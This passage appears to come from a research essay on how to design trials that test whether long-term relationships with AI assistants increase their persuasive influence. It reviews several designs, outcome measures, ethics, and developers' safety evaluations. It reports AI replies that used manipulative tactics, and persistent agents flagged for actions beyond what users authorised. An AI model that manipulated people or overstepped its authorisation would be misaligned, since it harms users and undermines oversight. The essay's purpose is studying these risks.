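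Most existing trials are far too small to detect a d of 0.1. *Tailored to you* aimed for 380 people per group, which gives at least 90% power to detect a plain difference of 0.30. If Kirk and colleagues had divided their 1,820 finishers equally among the four groups, the smallest change in susceptibility they could have reliably detected would have been about 0.26, or two-thirds more influence on the scale above. The French trial by Fréget and colleagues, with 12,365 people, is about the right size, but its participants only had to talk to an AI of their choice and answer two surveys. That is much cheaper than running a controlled AI for everyone. At Kirk and colleagues' rate of £12 an hour, paying half of 12,500 people for four hours of contact would cost £300,000.

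Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need in two ways. First, they can ask for people's opinions at the start and adjust for the answers. If the first rating correlates at 0.7 with the last, this removes about half of the random variation and so cuts the required sample by about half. Second, they can test several topics per person. If each participant rates four unrelated topics, and an AI argues about two of them chosen at random, 3,140 people provide about as many ratings as 12,500 people with one topic each. The reduction from this second method is smaller in practice, because people differ in how persuadable they are, and someone who has noticed one persuasion attempt may be on guard for the next.

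Attrition reduces these savings. If 85% of people finish, researchers must recruit about 14,800 to retain 12,500. People who dislike the AI are also likely to leave first. The regular users who remain would then look more persuadable than newcomers, even if contact had changed nobody. The second random draw can't correct this bias because it happens after those people have left. Researchers should invite everyone to the final session, including people who stopped talking to the AI in week two, and use Lee bounds to see how much the remaining attrition could change the result.

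The trial by Kirk and colleagues may already contain relevant data. In its political half, about 1,000 people rated their support for a policy before and after each conversation in which the AI argued for it. If the change in support per conversation grew over the four weeks with the warm versions of the AI but not with the cold ones, this would suggest that a warm relationship makes people easier to persuade. However, participants picked their own topics from a list of 25. They may have started with the topics they cared about most and ended with those on which they had no firm view and were easier to persuade, so the changes could have grown even if the relationship had no effect. This would matter less for the comparison between warm and cold versions, unless warmth also affected which topics people picked.

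### Randomising the number of sessions

Researchers could also randomly assign people to one, five or twenty sessions, all ending in the same week. This would show whether influence levels off after a few conversations or keeps growing.

The main drawback is a new imbalance between the groups, because people with twenty sessions have more chances to drop out and usually answer more questionnaires than people with one. Researchers can give everyone the same questionnaires on the same dates, but people with one session will then spend weeks answering questions about an AI they have barely used.

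### Randomising advice within ongoing use

Researchers can randomise the advice instead of the contact, so people don't have to follow a schedule. Suppose Nadia uses an assistant to plan meals. Every Friday it recommends one of two equally good dishes, chosen at random. If she cooks the recommended dish far more often than the other, the recommendation influences her, and researchers can check whether this influence grows over the months. Researchers who study health apps call this design a micro-randomised trial.

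Such a trial can be small because each person makes many decisions. Suppose the recommendation raises the chance that someone cooks a dish by 20 percentage points at first and by 30 later. To detect that increase, researchers need about 3,140 decisions, half early and half late. If we treat the decisions as independent, about 400 people could provide these by each making one decision on each of eight Fridays.

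This design shows the effect of each piece of advice, but not why the effect changes. Nadia may follow the assistant more in December because she trusts it more, because she is busier or because a model update improved its recipes. Giving people the assistant at randomly staggered times helps, because researchers can then compare someone in week 12 with someone in week 1 on the same Friday. One recommendation can also affect later choices. If Nadia cooks lentils this week on the assistant's advice, she may want something else next week, whatever it recommends.

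### Encouraging use instead of requiring it

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose who gets encouragement to use an AI, such as a free subscription or regular reminders, and people then decide whether to use it. The design suits studies of long relationships because nobody has to talk to an AI they dislike or give up one they depend on. The French trial resembles this design because the researchers asked people to talk to an AI but could not force them to.

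The calculation from the French example then gives the effect on people who use the AI because of the encouragement, if the encouragement affects outcomes only through use. A weekly reminder to "talk about how you feel" could violate this assumption, because it might prompt someone to call a friend instead.

The sample also has to be much larger. If encouragement leads an extra half of the group to use the AI, the average effect across the group is halved and the study needs four times as many people. A plain comparison for a d of 0.1 among these users would then need about 6,280 people per group, and the four-group trial about 50,000 in all. If only an extra fifth took up the offer, the study would need 25 times the original numbers. The results also apply only to people whose use of the AI depends on a free subscription or a reminder, which excludes the most attached users because they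 would have used it anyway.

### Switching memory off for some real users

A company with millions of users could randomly give some of them an assistant that does not remember earlier conversations, and compare the two groups months later. A university could not easily reproduce this, because the company's users would have their own reasons for using the product and could build a long history with it.

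Sample size would be less of a problem than in other trials. If a company changed the memory setting for 100,000 people, kept a comparison group of the same size, and got survey answers from 5% of each group, it could detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. But people who feel close to the assistant may be more likely to answer, and memory could affect how many people feel close to it, so the respondents in the two groups might not be comparable. The company would also have to survey people who have left for a competitor.

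Varying the AI's memory among new accounts would be fairer than removing it from existing ones. Suddenly removing it could distress users, as Replika's 2023 update did, and the experiment would then partly measure their reaction to the loss.

An assistant without memory is also less useful, so if people follow its advice less often, the reason may be that the advice is worse. Adding a third group whose assistant remembers practical facts, such as allergies and job titles, but not personal conversations could help. Even then, users may remember months of kind replies from an assistant that keeps no record of them.

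Outside researchers can't run such an experiment without a company's cooperation. Mitchell and colleagues note that private companies own most of the records of long-term use, and they call for policies that would let public and company research inform each other. They also warn that a model's estimates of people's beliefs from their messages are weak approximations, and that a person who never mentions a psychological state may still be in it. Companies might be tempted to use such estimates instead of surveys.

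### Waiting until contact ends

A person may agree with an AI right after a month of conversations because the last conversation is still fresh in her mind. Researchers can separate this from a lasting change by ending contact and randomly assigning people to a persuasion attempt, by either the familiar AI or an unfamiliar one, after one day, two weeks or three months. Each person gets only one attempt, because an earlier attempt could affect how she responds to a later one. If the familiar AI's advantage disappears within two weeks, it depends more on recent contact than on a lasting bond.

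Measuring an effect after a delay requires a larger sample if the effect has shrunk. In one of the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect shrank to 36% of its initial size in a month. Detecting an effect that much smaller with the same reliability takes almost eight times as many people.

### What to measure

Studies need to measure actions as well as opinions, because people can change what they do without changing their minds very much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. After talking to an AI, participants rated their beliefs, then had the chance to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition, and a financial one, such as donating. On health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to make these commitments even though the AI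 strengthened their beliefs less.

Chat records can't replace measures of outcomes either. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions called for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. An AI that influences people through a long relationship might use even fewer recognisable tactics.

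A trial should also measure how people weigh an AI's advice against their own information:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose Nadia sees a small poll in which 40% of residents support a new tram line, and an AI tells her that its own poll of the same size found 60%. If she estimates support at 50%, she gives the AI's poll a weight of 0.5, which is right for two equally good polls. If she estimates 55% after eight weeks with the AI, the weight has risen to 0.75. The researchers know how good each source is, so this rise is a clear sign of too much trust. It is much harder to say how far someone should trust an AI on whether to leave a job.

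Researchers could measure the range of people consulted by asking participants to list everyone they discussed a recent decision with and to note whether each person agreed with them.

Measuring people's beliefs about subjects the AI never raised provides a useful check, even in a study with no persuasion attempt. If people's views on trams appear to change after eight weeks of talking about recipes, the cause may be a general shift in mood or in how they use rating scales.

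### Building a bond in order to use it

In a two-stage trial, researchers encourage people to trust an AI and then use that trust to influence them. If the topic is trivial, the persuasion does little damage, but a participant who has confided in the AI for two months could still feel betrayed when she learns that its kindness was meant to make her easier to influence. The argument for running such trials is that companies already build warm AI systems that remember their users, and nobody knows how much influence this creates. The Google DeepMind researchers wrote that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible. A trial therefore can't test whether a familiar AI could persuade people to hand over their savings.

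Existing trials have used several safeguards. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, every conversation had a button that let participants stop and alert the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. They also received educational resources every week and, at the end, an extensive explanation of the research and advice on relationships with AI. In *Tailored to you*, everyone, including people who left early, learned which version of the AI they had used and could ask the researchers to delete their data permanently. In the manipulation studies, participants watched a video explaining the research and had to take a comprehension quiz.

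A quiz can test whether people understood the debriefing, but not whether the AI still influences them. Researchers should ask for opinions again after the debriefing and follow up with people whose views have not returned to where they would have been without the persuasion attempt. The group that the AI didn't try to persuade provides the comparison. A debriefing may also do little to reduce attachment, since knowing that a bond was part of an experiment doesn't necessarily end it. Researchers should also test how ending contact with the AI affects people. In the four-week trial, 15.8% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest AI felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

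Consent is harder in a long study than in a short one, because a form signed at the start can't fully inform someone about a bond she hasn't yet developed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which people renew or change their permission as the study goes on. But a person who has become attached may agree to continue because she doesn't want to lose the AI, so a human researcher should ask her without the AI taking part in the conversation.

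Researchers should tell participants from the start that an AI may try to change their minds. This warning will probably make participants more cautious and reduce the measured effect, but the comparison between groups stays fair if everyone receives it. The AI should also be no warmer than products people already use, and it should not use private confessions in its arguments. These limits would make the trial less informative about the worst cases, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

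Simulated users would avoid these problems, and researchers could use them to screen an AI before real people talk to it. But simulated users are a poor substitute for the trial, because in the manipulation studies the AI used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulations tend to become unrealistic over long periods.

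### What AI developers currently test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (updated April 2026) includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and this could reasonably result in severe harm. The wording could cover influence that builds up over months, but the framework doesn't specify a test with repeated sessions. It describes research on manipulation as nascent and says the threshold may change.

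*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the nine DeepMind studies as the foundation for how Google tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant who used the AI in those studies had one conversation of at least five turns. King's next steps include audio, video, images and AI agents, as well as ethical ways to study deeply held personal beliefs, but not longer contact.

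OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. These tests use difficult cases based on real use to check whether the model's replies follow OpenAI's rules, such as the rule against presenting itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. They do not measure whether teenagers come to rely on the model. OpenAI also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, but those tests concerned self-harm and violence.

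The system card has an appendix on dots, the persistent agents. OpenAI gave the underlying model simulated time budgets of up to a year and checked whether it still obeyed restrictions and avoided deceiving users. In another test, dots completed a series of related tasks, and reviewers looked for actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. They flagged 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% of runs with ten. Longer use can evidently reveal problems that a short test would miss. But these tests measure the agent's behaviour over time, not changes in the user's opinions or habits.

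Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes single-turn and multi-turn tests of how the model handles harmful requests, and tests of whether it would run influence operations on its own. The system card for Claude Opus 5 adds a multi-turn test on election integrity that counts failed and borderline responses. A multi-turn test can be a single long conversation. These tests score what the model writes and don't measure whether anyone believes it.

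Google's tests measure how people change within a single session. OpenAI's tests of dots cover long periods but don't measure changes in people. A developer could combine the two approaches with fairly little extra work, because Google has released the materials for its manipulation studies. Google's researchers or an outside team could first give half of the participants a few weeks of ordinary conversations with the AI, then run the existing study on everyone.
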